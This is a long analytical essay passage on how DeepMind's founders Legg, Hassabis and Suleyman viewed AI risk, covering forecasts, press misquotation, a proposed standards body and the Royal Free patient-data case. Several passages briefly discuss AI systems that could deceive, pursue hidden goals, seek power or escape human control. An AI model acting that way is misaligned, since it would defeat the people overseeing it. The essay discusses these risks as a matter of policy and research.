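Legg thought prolonged suffering "quite unlikely". He expected a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people to do so efficiently, and he didn't think anyone would design a machine to make people suffer as much as possible. He considered only these two possibilities. Prolonged suffering could also occur if, for example, a person used an obedient machine to oppress others, or a machine had a goal that required keeping people alive in bad conditions.

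One LessWrong reader thought Legg had overestimated the risk of extinction. The reader argued that almost any intelligent agent would value history and might keep some humans as evidence of what alien species could be like, in case it ever met one. This isn't very comforting, since the same reader expected humans to dwindle to a tiny fraction of one percent of the ecosystem. The possibility also weakens Legg's reassurance about suffering, which depends on the machine killing people quickly.

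Legg was asked which existential risk would do most harm to his own long-term goals if nobody did anything to reduce it. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, and admitted that he knew little about pathogens. His answer is a ranking under that assumption, and AI could come first whether its probability was 2% or 50%.

Asked about funding, Legg said the work needed much more money, but money alone was unlikely to help much and could even make things worse. He saw culture as the bigger obstacle, and expected the serious study of AGI risk to stay on the fringe until people began to believe they might live to see AGI. Legg told Patel in 2023 that DeepMind's first recruit for AGI safety, in about 2013, would only do it part time because he feared it might hurt his career.

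Legg also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but he was wary of what would happen when it rose. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "start to secretly panic" and set off an arms race. He was right to expect a race, but people who already took the danger seriously started much of it, and they did so in public. Musk, for example, was already worried about AI when he helped to set up OpenAI, long before most researchers were.

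### Whether safety can come before AGI

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to solve AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work, so he couldn't see how they would make it safe. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying in advance, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" until researchers had a concrete understanding of AGI.

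His 2009 blog post "Funding safe AGI" had proposed a plan based on this view. A parent organisation would back several competing teams and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would switch to making that team's design as safe as possible.

Legg's former boss Ben Goertzel, who was an adviser to the Singularity Institute, also rejected its approach. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he argued at length against the idea that anyone who built an advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. Goertzel doubted that such a proof was possible, and wanted to build simple AGI systems and study how they behaved.

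The institute's argument depends on developers having only one attempt. Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching early versions fail, but an early version that is more capable than its makers may prevent them from correcting it. In that case, the safety work must be finished before anyone switches the machine on, and several teams racing one another are less likely to wait for it than one careful project.

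A LessWrong reader replied to Legg more directly, writing that understanding AGI isn't the same as trying to build it, so researchers could study a space of possible designs, verify that it was safe, and only then explore inside it. Legg's own thesis shows this kind of work is possible, since it is full of proofs about AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build because it needs infinite computing power. In 2008 he had hoped more people would look into whether AIXI theory could help with the study of safety.

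Such proofs hold only for designs inside the chosen space, so researchers have to guess which space the first AGI will come from. In 2011 they would probably have guessed wrong. Later developments support Legg on this point. The systems that now come closest to AGI are large networks trained on human writing, and much of the useful safety research of recent years consists of experiments on those networks.

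His plan had a different weakness. It would work only if the parent organisation noticed that a team was getting close and still had enough time to make the design safe. Two months after publishing it, he gave a talk at Birkbeck describing a future in which superintelligence might appear suddenly, while many groups were working on AGI and nobody had a theory of safety. In that future, the parent organisation could slow down its own teams but not anyone else's. In any case, DeepMind became one of the teams trying to build AGI, not the parent organisation.

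### How the press used the interview

After Google bought DeepMind and agreed to an ethics board, journalists looked for what the founders had said about AI and easily found the interview. One news article about Google's internal committee on the dangers of AI reported that Legg thought "the team's advances" could wipe out humanity. As evidence, it quoted his statement that "human extinction will probably occur", followed by his remark about the number one risk.

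Both quotations are accurate, but the article left out Legg's next sentence, in which he distinguished one year from a million. Plenty of people would expect humans to die out over a million years, whatever they thought of AI. Legg had also blamed "technology" in general, and the article changed this to DeepMind's own work. In the next few lines of the same answer, he gave a chance of up to 50% that everyone dies within a year of human-level AI. That estimate could have made a more alarming story, but the article used a vaguer sentence that sounded worse.

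Legg's thesis has also been quoted out of context. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for newcomers written about two years after the sale, reports that Legg said in interviews that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power" and the top risk of the century. The quoted phrase comes from the thesis, where it follows an "if" and leads into a hopeful ending. Together, the two statements make him sound more certain of disaster than he was in either source.

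### Later views

Legg continued to treat extinction as a real possibility. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he had become fairly optimistic about avoiding extinction. Later that year he told TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would solve the problem by 2028, and said, "I have a feeling this is doable." TIME described the problem as making powerful AI systems behave as their creators intend and preventing a catastrophe caused by a system that develops harmful goals of its own.

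He argued that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting a machine to understand human values, and that many pessimists hadn't changed their minds in response. The argument has some merit, since today's language models can discuss what people value in great detail, which hardly anyone expected in 2009. But understanding values is different from acting on them, and TIME's definition of the problem is about how systems behave.

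Combining the 70% with Legg's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by 2028 gives a 15% chance (0.5 × 0.3) of AGI by that date with the problem unsolved, if the two are independent. They probably aren't. Legg's theory is that people learn how to make AGI safe as they find out what it looks like, so a world that gets AGI early is also more likely to have a solution, and the figure would be below 15%. The institute's theory is that early AGI leaves less time for safety work, so the figure would be higher, up to 30%. Even a complete solution would protect people only if every developer used it.

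Legg described a possible solution to Patel. A very capable system is hard to contain, he said, so it has to be ethical from the start. Before acting, it should reason explicitly about its options and their likely consequences and judge them by ethical principles people have given it, and people should check its reasoning. Some readers on LessWrong thought he had missed the central difficulty, which is that training can produce a system that reasons well about ethics but pursues a different goal. Others replied that the checks on its reasoning were meant to catch this.

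The plan depends on people being able to read an AI's reasoning, and by 2026 Legg's colleagues were worried about losing that ability. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote about keeping AI reasoning open to inspection in one of the first essays from the DeepMind Institute, which Legg edits. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, Shah and Dragan were worried by a decline in the transparency of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought that competition could weaken companies' incentive to fix this and that regulation might help. They also thought developers could keep building more capable models if they designed them to be transparent.

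Legg sounded more cautious that month than he had in 2023. He told the Financial Times that capabilities must not outrun safety controls. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed slowing the release of frontier models without pausing them, and Constantin reports that Legg called the proposal "worth considering". The institute's launch essay, which Legg wrote with Hassabis and Google's James Manyika, lists loss of control over future self-improving systems as a concern.

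Researchers still disagree about whether present methods will work on superhuman systems. Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that he expects to see problems coming, and that researchers can already practise on the underlying challenges. He accepted that some risk remains when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, was less comfortable about that step. He told Tom Reed in June 2026 that the companies' plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence that they would keep working as systems went from human-level to superhuman.

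Britain's AI Security Institute came to a similar view. The institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported on 30 November in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The outcome to which Legg gave a 70% chance could still happen, but with 2028 little more than a year away, his estimate now looks too high.

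## Demis Hassabis's scientific framing and his warning against moving fast

Legg gave numerical estimates in public and then largely stopped speaking publicly, while Hassabis continued for more than fifteen years. Hassabis spoke mostly about what AI could do for science, and he usually described the dangers without estimating their probability. He gave his best-known warning, against "moving fast and breaking things", in November 2022, almost nine years after the sale to Google, though people often use it to illustrate what DeepMind's founders believed in their early years.

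### Public statements from 2010 to 2021

At the Singularity Summit in August 2010, Hassabis paused halfway through announcing his subject, then said "AGI". To Hodson, he seemed to have just realised that he was about to state his ambition out loud. That week Hassabis also gave The Kurzweil Library a 50-year estimate, but it was only for copying the brain cell by cell, so we can't infer from it when he expected his own approach to succeed.

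In 2024 Hassabis recalled that the founders had thought of DeepMind as a 20-year project, which would put AGI around 2030. He sounded less hurried in February 2015, when DeepMind published its Atari program and he was asked about Musk's warnings. He agreed there were risks to bear in mind, but said that any technology worth worrying about was decades away. Two decades from then would have been 2035, while the mean of Legg's published forecast was 2028. The two founders may have disagreed, or Hassabis may have had something more powerful than AGI in mind, and he also had a commercial reason to sound calm.

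Hassabis spoke most readily about the danger of misuse. In January 2015 he told the journalist Steven Levy that AI, like any technology, was neutral and that people could use it for good or bad. Legg worried more about a machine that pursues the wrong goal regardless of who owns it. Hassabis took that worry seriously too. That same month, he and DeepMind's other two founders signed an open letter calling for research to make sure that AI systems do what people want.

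Hassabis came closest to his later warning in January 2017, at a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California. On a panel about superintelligence, he said that developers had to avoid a race to the finish in which they cut corners on safety, and that he expected this to be a hard problem for national governments. He also signed the conference's principles, including one that teams should cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety standards. His 2022 warning had the same substance but added a complaint about how other researchers were already behaving.

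### AGI as a scientific instrument

A few weeks before AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, Hassabis told the Observer that DeepMind was working on "potentially a meta-solution to any problem". He argued that many fields had become so complex and produced so much information that even the cleverest people struggled to master one in a lifetime. He thought a system that turned raw information into usable knowledge would help with all of them, so it made sense to build it first.

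*Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (Whipple, 2018) profiled Hassabis as a "publicity-shy geek" in December 2018. That month, he told The Times that the world needed an exponential improvement in either human behaviour or technology, and that he saw little sign of better behaviour. Anyone who accepts this argument has a strong reason not to wait. Hassabis made almost the same case to TIME in April 2025. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) quotes him comparing AI to the cavalry and doubting that people would act together quickly enough on climate change.

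Hassabis's case for building AGI assumes that people are bad at collective action, but the international rules he wants for AGI depend on collective action. He has noticed the problem. In February 2025 he attended a summit in Paris at which the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety. He told Axios that countries seemed to be cooperating less, as they were on climate, and that this "doesn't bode well" (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*).

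Hassabis treats the size of the danger as a scientific question that researchers have too little data to answer. When Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power by default or only in unlikely cases, Hassabis answered that the risks were unknown. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were on both sides of the argument. He wanted researchers to measure the risk and deal with it in advance, because finding out afterwards could be extremely dangerous. He said that some things had turned out easier than the pessimists expected, but that significant risk remained.

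This is a sensible research programme, but it doesn't settle how fast to go while the research is unfinished. In 2026, Hassabis cited the disagreement among experts as a reason for "cautious optimism". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that Hassabis had glossed over what the experts disagree about, which is whether the chance of total catastrophe is around 5% or at least 50%, when even a 5% chance of crashing would be enough to ground an airliner.

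Hassabis presents himself as the right sort of person to run the experiments. He told Perrigo that he was a scientist first, an entrepreneur second and a technologist last. In a conversation with Manyika published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he called the scientific method arguably the most important idea people have had for making progress, and said that nothing thrilled him more than discovering something for the first time.

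The *Book review* quotes an exchange in which Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he continued doing AI research if he expected political systems to use it to terrorise people. Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

### The plan for a secluded laboratory

In private, Hassabis was more specific about how the last steps to superintelligence should go: a secluded group of elite scientists would take them. Mallaby, in passages quoted by the *Book review*, traces this idea to the secret camp in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs, and to the space station in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, where a gifted boy trains to command a war against an alien species.

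According to Mallaby, Hassabis assumed that AI was most likely to be safe in a "singleton" scenario, roughly one in which a single project reaches superintelligence with no rival close behind. A team with no competitor could stop for a year to check its work without falling behind. But nobody outside could check the team, and the plan depended on most of the best researchers joining it. The founding of OpenAI in 2015 made that very unlikely.

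The Manhattan Project is also an awkward model. Its scientists began because they feared Germany would get the bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered. Some of them then petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan. Scientists in a secluded laboratory may control the experiment but have no say in how the result is used, especially if someone else owns the laboratory.

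In March 2022, Hassabis said on DeepMind's own podcast that he wouldn't be very surprised if AGI arrived within the next decade or two. He thought that as systems approached AGI, the best course might be to pause work on improving their performance and analyse them in minute detail, perhaps even proving mathematically what their limits were. He wanted the world's best minds to help, and had already raised the idea with the mathematician Terence Tao.

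Both versions include time to study the system before the final step, and both rely on exceptionally able people. On the podcast, Hassabis invited the scientific world to join the work, while in Mallaby's account a chosen few would do it out of sight. Mallaby says the private version "bubbled up in conversation periodically", which sounds more like a recurring daydream than a concrete plan.

Hassabis later hoped for an international body to oversee the last steps to AGI, according to *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are*, The Wire's review of Mallaby's book. He modelled it on CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund jointly. The review counts it among the failed attempts to govern AI.

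### The TIME interview of November 2022

Hassabis gave his warning in an interview with Perrigo a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so he was not responding to its launch. The warning reads like a response because TIME published the interview on 12 January 2023, in *DeepMind's CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He's Urging Caution*. By then ChatGPT was famous, and the article discussed it at some length.

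Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He was referring to an old Facebook motto that encouraged engineers to release their work first and fix the problems later. He thought AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and he urged his competitors to be more careful. He said not everybody was thinking about this. He compared people in the field to experimentalists, "many of whom don't realize they're holding dangerous material", and said the public were the guinea pigs.

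The comparison fits his view of AGI as a scientific problem. The danger he describes is a laboratory accident, caused by someone who means no harm but doesn't understand the material they are working with. A careful scientist can avoid causing one by testing the material before it leaves the lab. The comparison is less helpful about what that scientist should do when another scientist nearby is careless.

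Hassabis told TIME that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing their findings openly, because "freeloaders" were reading the research and contributing nothing. He said these included nation states but declined to name any.

DeepMind had faced this choice earlier in 2022, over a paper on a language model called Chinchilla. The company's researchers had found that the industry was training language models inefficiently, by making them too large and giving them too little text. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's previous model, Gopher, and learned from more than four times as much text, yet it performed better for about the same amount of computing. Any company that read the paper could therefore get a more capable model from the computers it already had.

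Hassabis said that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the paper would be unethical, since less scrupulous companies could use the method to release powerful systems without safeguards. DeepMind published anyway, partly because "we weren't the only people to know". That may well have been true, and withholding the paper might have achieved little. But companies in a race are usually close to the same discoveries, so they can usually give this reason for publishing.

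Hassabis showed more restraint with Sparrow, DeepMind's own chatbot. The company was considering a private test in 2023 and holding Sparrow back to add features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing its sources. "It's right to be cautious on that front," he said. Google opened a different chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

The article also contains evidence that the main idea of his warning predates the sale to Google. Alan Eustace, who led Google's scouting trip to DeepMind in 2013, said that Hassabis raised the dangers in their first conversation. He remembered Hassabis wanting to understand the long-term effects on society before anyone invented the technology. Eustace was recalling the conversation about nine years later, though, and had been on the buyer's side.

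### Urging caution while trying to win

Hassabis was asking his competitors to slow down. Half a year later, about five months after the public began using ChatGPT, he told Mallaby, "This is wartime," and said that OpenAI and its backer Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Mallaby described the usual complaint about Hassabis, that he is so consumed with winning, and with being the person who brings AI to the world, that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby added that successful founders are often like this.

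TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, reports that Hassabis conceded he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. The summary also gives the usual defence that one company can't easily slow down by itself in a race that now includes China. On this argument, if DeepMind stopped, less careful developers would get to AGI first and nobody would be any safer.

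The defence works only if DeepMind is more careful than its rivals and its presence does not make them go faster. The second condition looks doubtful. Chinchilla showed every competitor how to train better models, and each company's effort to catch up gives its rivals a reason to hurry. When Google's Gemini 3 overtook its rivals in late 2025, OpenAI declared an internal "code red". By the following summer Google was behind again, and an engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race".

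The *Book review* is sceptical about China's part in this. It argues that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, started the race for reasons unrelated to China, and that nuclear treaties show that countries even more hostile to each other can cooperate. The reviewer also thinks that Hassabis has divided his effort between trying to be a scientist like Einstein and trying to steer humanity through the arrival of AGI, as Ender does in the war, when the steering is a full-time job.

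### A shorter timeline

Hassabis's forecasts have moved much closer since DeepMind became famous.

| When he spoke | How far off he put AGI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | decades, for any AI worth worrying about | 2035 or later |
| March 2022 | no great surprise within a decade or two | by 2032 to 2042 |
| April 2025 | perhaps five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| May 2026 | four years, or even sooner | 2030 or earlier |
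| October 2026 | two to three years | late 2028 to late 2029 |

The May figure comes from Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), which reported that Hassabis was increasingly confident the industry had found the right technical approach. The October figure comes from Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), which notes that news outlets disagree about what he said earlier in the year. Even so, his estimate is clearly moving closer, and he said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer."

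Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. He also wants AI to come up with conjectures worth proving, not just prove ones that someone else has posed.

That is much closer to Legg's "full AGI" than to his "minimal AGI". Legg's forecast implies full AGI in about 2031 to 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. Hassabis, who in 2015 was the founder telling people they had decades, now expects it sooner than that.

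Hassabis's list of dangers has grown more specific as the expected dates for AGI have come closer. In 2025 he told Perrigo that his two main worries were that individuals or rogue states would use AI to do harm, for instance by designing toxins with systems built to find cures, and that people would lose control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. That June, in Wired's *Demis Hassabis on the Future of Work in the Age of AI* (2025), he said it could be very bad if developers built the first such systems unsafely or with the wrong values. At Stanford a year later, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford GSB.

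### The proposed standards body

Hassabis set out his most detailed remedy so far in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. He wrote that developers could deal with the technical risks if they had enough time, but that "as a field and as a wider society" people were not giving themselves that time. He wanted the United States to set up a standards body for the most capable AI models.

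His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the American securities industry pays for and that polices brokers under government supervision. The new body would work as follows:

- It would set thresholds on a group of benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that passed them would count as "frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether its code was open or closed. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.
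- Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.
- The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, for signs of deception, and for attempts to get around safeguards. It would eventually write tests that developers had not seen, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.
- Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.
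- If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that independent experts should hold a majority on the board and that he wanted it running before the end of the year. He called recent AI-driven cyber risks "warning shots". He thought that within 18 months the same abilities and worse ones could be in open-source models that no government could control. The American government had just used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, without any established procedure, and Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a government agency with the power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

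Soares complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. This is a little unfair, because a model that failed the mandatory tests could not go on sale in the United States. But the essay doesn't explain what would trigger a slowdown or how anyone would enforce it. Other critics worried that the industry would come to control a regulator it paid for. An independent majority on the board would help if the companies did not choose its members.

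A more serious gap is that the tests begin when a company is ready to release a model. A laboratory could build a far more powerful system, keep it inside the company and use it for AI research without facing any of the essay's tests. The secluded laboratory that Hassabis imagined, because he was worried about the last steps to superintelligence, would have worked this way. The proposal covers the dangers of selling AI to the public better than it covers those last steps.

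The proposed order of events also fits badly with his timeline. Binding rules would come only after the voluntary tests had been shown to work, and Kanchwala reports that in October he said "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Waiting for good evidence is reasonable when there is plenty of time, but Hassabis was forecasting AGI in two to three years. He had also just warned a summit in Dublin that a serious security incident was likely within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards.

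Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August 2026 to become its chairman and, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026), chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that it was critical to get the next steps right. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs DeepMind day to day, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

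## Mustafa Suleyman's ethics programme and the health review panel

Suleyman talked about the dangers of AI as readily as the other two founders, but he usually meant different ones. He worried about who would control AI and who would gain nothing from it, and he hoped to use it against poverty and disease. According to the Berggruen Institute's *Mustafa Suleyman*, he left Oxford at 19 to help set up a telephone counselling service. He then worked as a policy officer for Ken Livingstone, the Mayor of London, and helped start a conflict-resolution consultancy.

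### Superintelligence as a "distraction"

At the start of 2015, the founders Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman published a joint essay, *General Purpose Learning Machines*, in which they wrote that everyone should think very seriously about the safety and ethics of AI. They denied that human-level AI was imminent and expected the remaining problems to take "a generation of talented researchers", which would leave some time for the safety questions. That wording is vague enough to fit both Legg's estimate of 2028 and Hassabis's "decades".

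Suleyman was blunter when he spoke alone. On 5 June 2015, he told a Bloomberg conference in London that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". Mizroch (2015) reported the talk for The Wall Street Journal in *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic*. Suleyman called AI a very powerful tool and said people would control it and limit its capabilities, as they do with washing machines and tractors. According to Business Insider's *Google*, he also spent several minutes on slides of impending natural disasters, which he thought were more worth worrying about.

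In the full quotation, which comes later in Mizroch's article, Suleyman used "preposterous" to describe spending time now on "consciousness and robot rights". Mizroch opens the article, however, by saying that Google's researchers think anyone who talks about AI destroying humanity is being "preposterous". Suleyman thought extinction got too much attention, but he did not call the idea absurd.

Suleyman's point about attention has some merit. He later argued that people in government who heard about superintelligence tended to dismiss the whole subject as speculation. His comparison with a tractor is much weaker because it assumes that people could always limit the machine, which Legg doubted. A tractor can't redesign itself or resist being switched off, and Suleyman gave no argument that people could always limit a machine that can.

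Suleyman and Legg may also have disagreed about dates. Fortune (2016) reported in October that Suleyman thought AI was still decades away from replacing people at work on a large scale. Legg had given human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If Suleyman expected human-level AI to take decades, he had a good reason to deal with present harms first.

Suleyman held to this view for a long time. In September 2023 he was still calling the existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" from "like 101 more practical issues" (Confino, 2023). By December 2025, when he was running a superintelligence team at Microsoft, his view was much closer to Legg's 2008 thesis than to the washing machine comparison. In an interview with Bloomberg (2025), he defined superintelligence as a system that can learn any new task and outperform all humans combined at every task, a higher bar than the usual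 definition. He said it came with "a great deal of risk" and that it was very uncertain how anyone would contain or align it.

### Who gains and who decides

Suleyman set out his concerns most fully in "Harnessing technology to challenge inequality", a November 2017 Financial Times essay reprinted in *DeepMind 联合创始人 Mustafa 谈 AI 能否带来平等* (杨, 2017). He described three imbalances between the technology industry and everyone else.

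He began with the gap between the people who build technology and the people who use it. Silicon Valley salaries were twice the median wage in the rest of the United States, and its workforce did not resemble the country in gender, race or class. He thought such a narrow group would cause harms it didn't foresee. His second concern was that outsiders had little idea how complex algorithms worked or how companies used data. He cited Joy Buolamwini, an MIT researcher who had shown the public how often facial recognition fails on people with darker skin. His last complaint was that founders have to chase numbers that impress investors, such as active users, but don't measure a company's effects on society. As a result, he wrote, some of the world's brightest people were personalising soda drinks while half a billion people had no clean water.

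He returned to these numbers in *DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman* (2018), an essay for Wired. He argued that companies optimise likes because counting them is far easier than understanding what being liked does to a person's self-esteem. Legg worried about a similar problem, but with a machine rather than a company pursuing the wrong goal. Suleyman wanted new ways for the public to take part directly in decisions about technology. The same month he gave a short talk, *Has Technology Lost Society's Trust?* (2018), on what technology companies had got wrong.

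Suleyman was also hopeful about AI. In June 2018 he told a United Nations meeting that it offered the best chance in generations to advance social justice and reduce suffering. The Economist published a version of the speech as *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress*. His examples included a DeepMind system that cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by around 30%. He named facial recognition in drones and biased predictive policing as risks, and proposed adding digital rights to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

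Even a company with excellent intentions and a diverse staff could cause the disaster Legg feared if its machine had the wrong goal. The harms Suleyman listed could come from a machine that did exactly what its owner wanted. Legg therefore looked for a safe design, while Suleyman looked for outsiders who could see what a company was doing and object to it. The harms on Suleyman's list already existed, so people could measure them and check whether a remedy worked. But his remedies required companies to accept outside scrutiny, and by his own account their incentives discouraged it. He called for "new incentive structures" without explaining who would create them.

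### DeepMind Ethics & Society

On 3 October 2017, shortly before the Financial Times essay, DeepMind opened a research unit to study these questions. Its leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that it was meant to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. Their premise was that AI should remain under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017) lists rigorous evidence, a diversity of voices and openness about who funded the work among the unit's principles.

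IBTimes UK reported that the unit had been in preparation for more than 18 months. It began with eight staff and six outside fellows, and DeepMind expected it to grow to about 25 people within a year. The fellows were:

- Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*
- Diane Coyle, an economist
- Edward Felten, a computer scientist who had advised the Obama White House
- Christiana Figueres, who had led the United Nations climate negotiations
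- James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey and later at Google
- Jeffrey Sachs, a development economist

Of the six fellows, only Bostrom was known mainly for work on the risk from AGI that concerned Legg. The fellows advised DeepMind but had no authority over its products or research, so the unit never provided oversight.

Some of the unit's work was public discussion. The Royal Society (2017) announced a joint lecture series on AI for 2018, and the unit worked with the RSA, a London charity, on a citizens' jury about automated decisions. The unit's research is harder to trace, partly because staff published it simply as DeepMind researchers. One of the best-known papers from DeepMind's ethics researchers is Iason Gabriel's "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). Gabriel argued that people disagree too deeply about morality for anyone to align AI with the one true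 moral theory, and that researchers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. His argument connects Suleyman's question of who decides with Legg's problem of giving a machine the right goal.

Harding was still co-lead when she appeared in *AI for everyone*, a 2019 episode of DeepMind's podcast. DeepMind later stopped using the unit's name, apparently without announcing its end, but continued to employ ethics researchers.

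### The Royal Free records

DeepMind Health was a harder test of Suleyman's ideas, because he ran it and it held information about real people. Its first product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital doctors and nurses to acute kidney injury. This sudden damage has few early symptoms but shows up in blood tests as a rise in creatinine, a waste product. Streams used no AI and relied on a formula that NHS England had already written to detect the rise.

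Clinicians at the Royal Free hospital trust in London approached DeepMind, and the two began working together in July 2015. On 30 September the trust signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, according to the National Law Review's *ICO Rules UK Hospital-DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply* (2017). In October and November the trust transferred five years of identifiable records for 1.6 million patients so that DeepMind could test the app.

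Old records had a clinical use, because the formula compares a new creatinine result with earlier ones. But kidney injury affects only 13 to 18% of people admitted to hospital. If that share held for these patients, at least 1.3 million of them had never had the condition. After New Scientist criticised the arrangement in April 2016, the trust and DeepMind replaced the contract with a clearer one in November, this time naming DeepMind as the other party.

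On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken the Data Protection Act (*Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust*, 2017). The trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) explains that the trust's shortcomings breached at least four of the Act's principles. The regulator asked the trust to sign a commitment to change its practices but did not fine it. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) suggests that a fine would have been hard to justify, because the law allowed one only for a breach likely to cause substantial damage or distress.

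The ruling was against the hospital trust, the Royal Free. In data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. The Royal Free was the controller and DeepMind its processor, so the trust had the legal duty to inform patients. Press reports often missed this. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*, for example, said the regulator had found DeepMind's own handling of the data unlawful.

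DeepMind accepted some moral responsibility anyway. It said it had underestimated the complexity of the rules on patient data, and had thought about what doctors and nurses wanted when it should also have answered to patients and the public. "We got that wrong," it wrote. In 2018 an audit by the law firm Linklaters found the Royal Free's current use of Streams lawful but recommended improvements. A former patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million patients, but the English courts threw out the claim.

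Four months after the ruling, Suleyman complained in the Financial Times that the public could not see how companies used data, without mentioning that 1.6 million people had been unable to see how his own company used theirs.

### How the review panel worked

Suleyman had already set up a body that could have raised such problems earlier. When he launched DeepMind Health in February 2016, three months after the transfer, he announced a panel of outsiders to review its work. It had nine members:

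- Julian Huppert, a former Member of Parliament, whom the others elected as chair
- Mike Bracken, who had led the British government's digital service
- Martin Bromiley, an airline pilot who campaigns on human error in medicine
- Elisabeth Buggins, a former chair of NHS organisations
- Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist
- Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet
- Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist
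- Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the RSA
- Sir John Tooke, a former president of the Academy of Medical Sciences

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) reported that its members had a budget of £50,000 a year from DeepMind, which they could spend on outside experts of their choice without asking permission. They signed no non-disclosure agreement, though Suleyman admitted that his lawyers "took a little more convincing". They could talk to journalists whenever they liked, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Hetan Shah, the director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised these terms in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies to copy them.

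The panel could make recommendations but couldn't stop a project or block a contract, and it depended on DeepMind for its funding and existence. Suleyman had appointed every member. The reviewers worked unpaid for the first two years to show their independence, then decided this was unsustainable and proposed a fee of £6,157 a year each. Under the new terms, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, and Suleyman, as head of applied AI, would make the final decision. Reviewers would also give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report.

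Before seeing the panel's first report, Suleyman wrote a foreword explaining why he wanted the panel. He said he had looked for people who could be angry and critical, because "We need people like that, to yell at us." He expected companies to behave differently if they opened themselves to scrutiny.

### The first report

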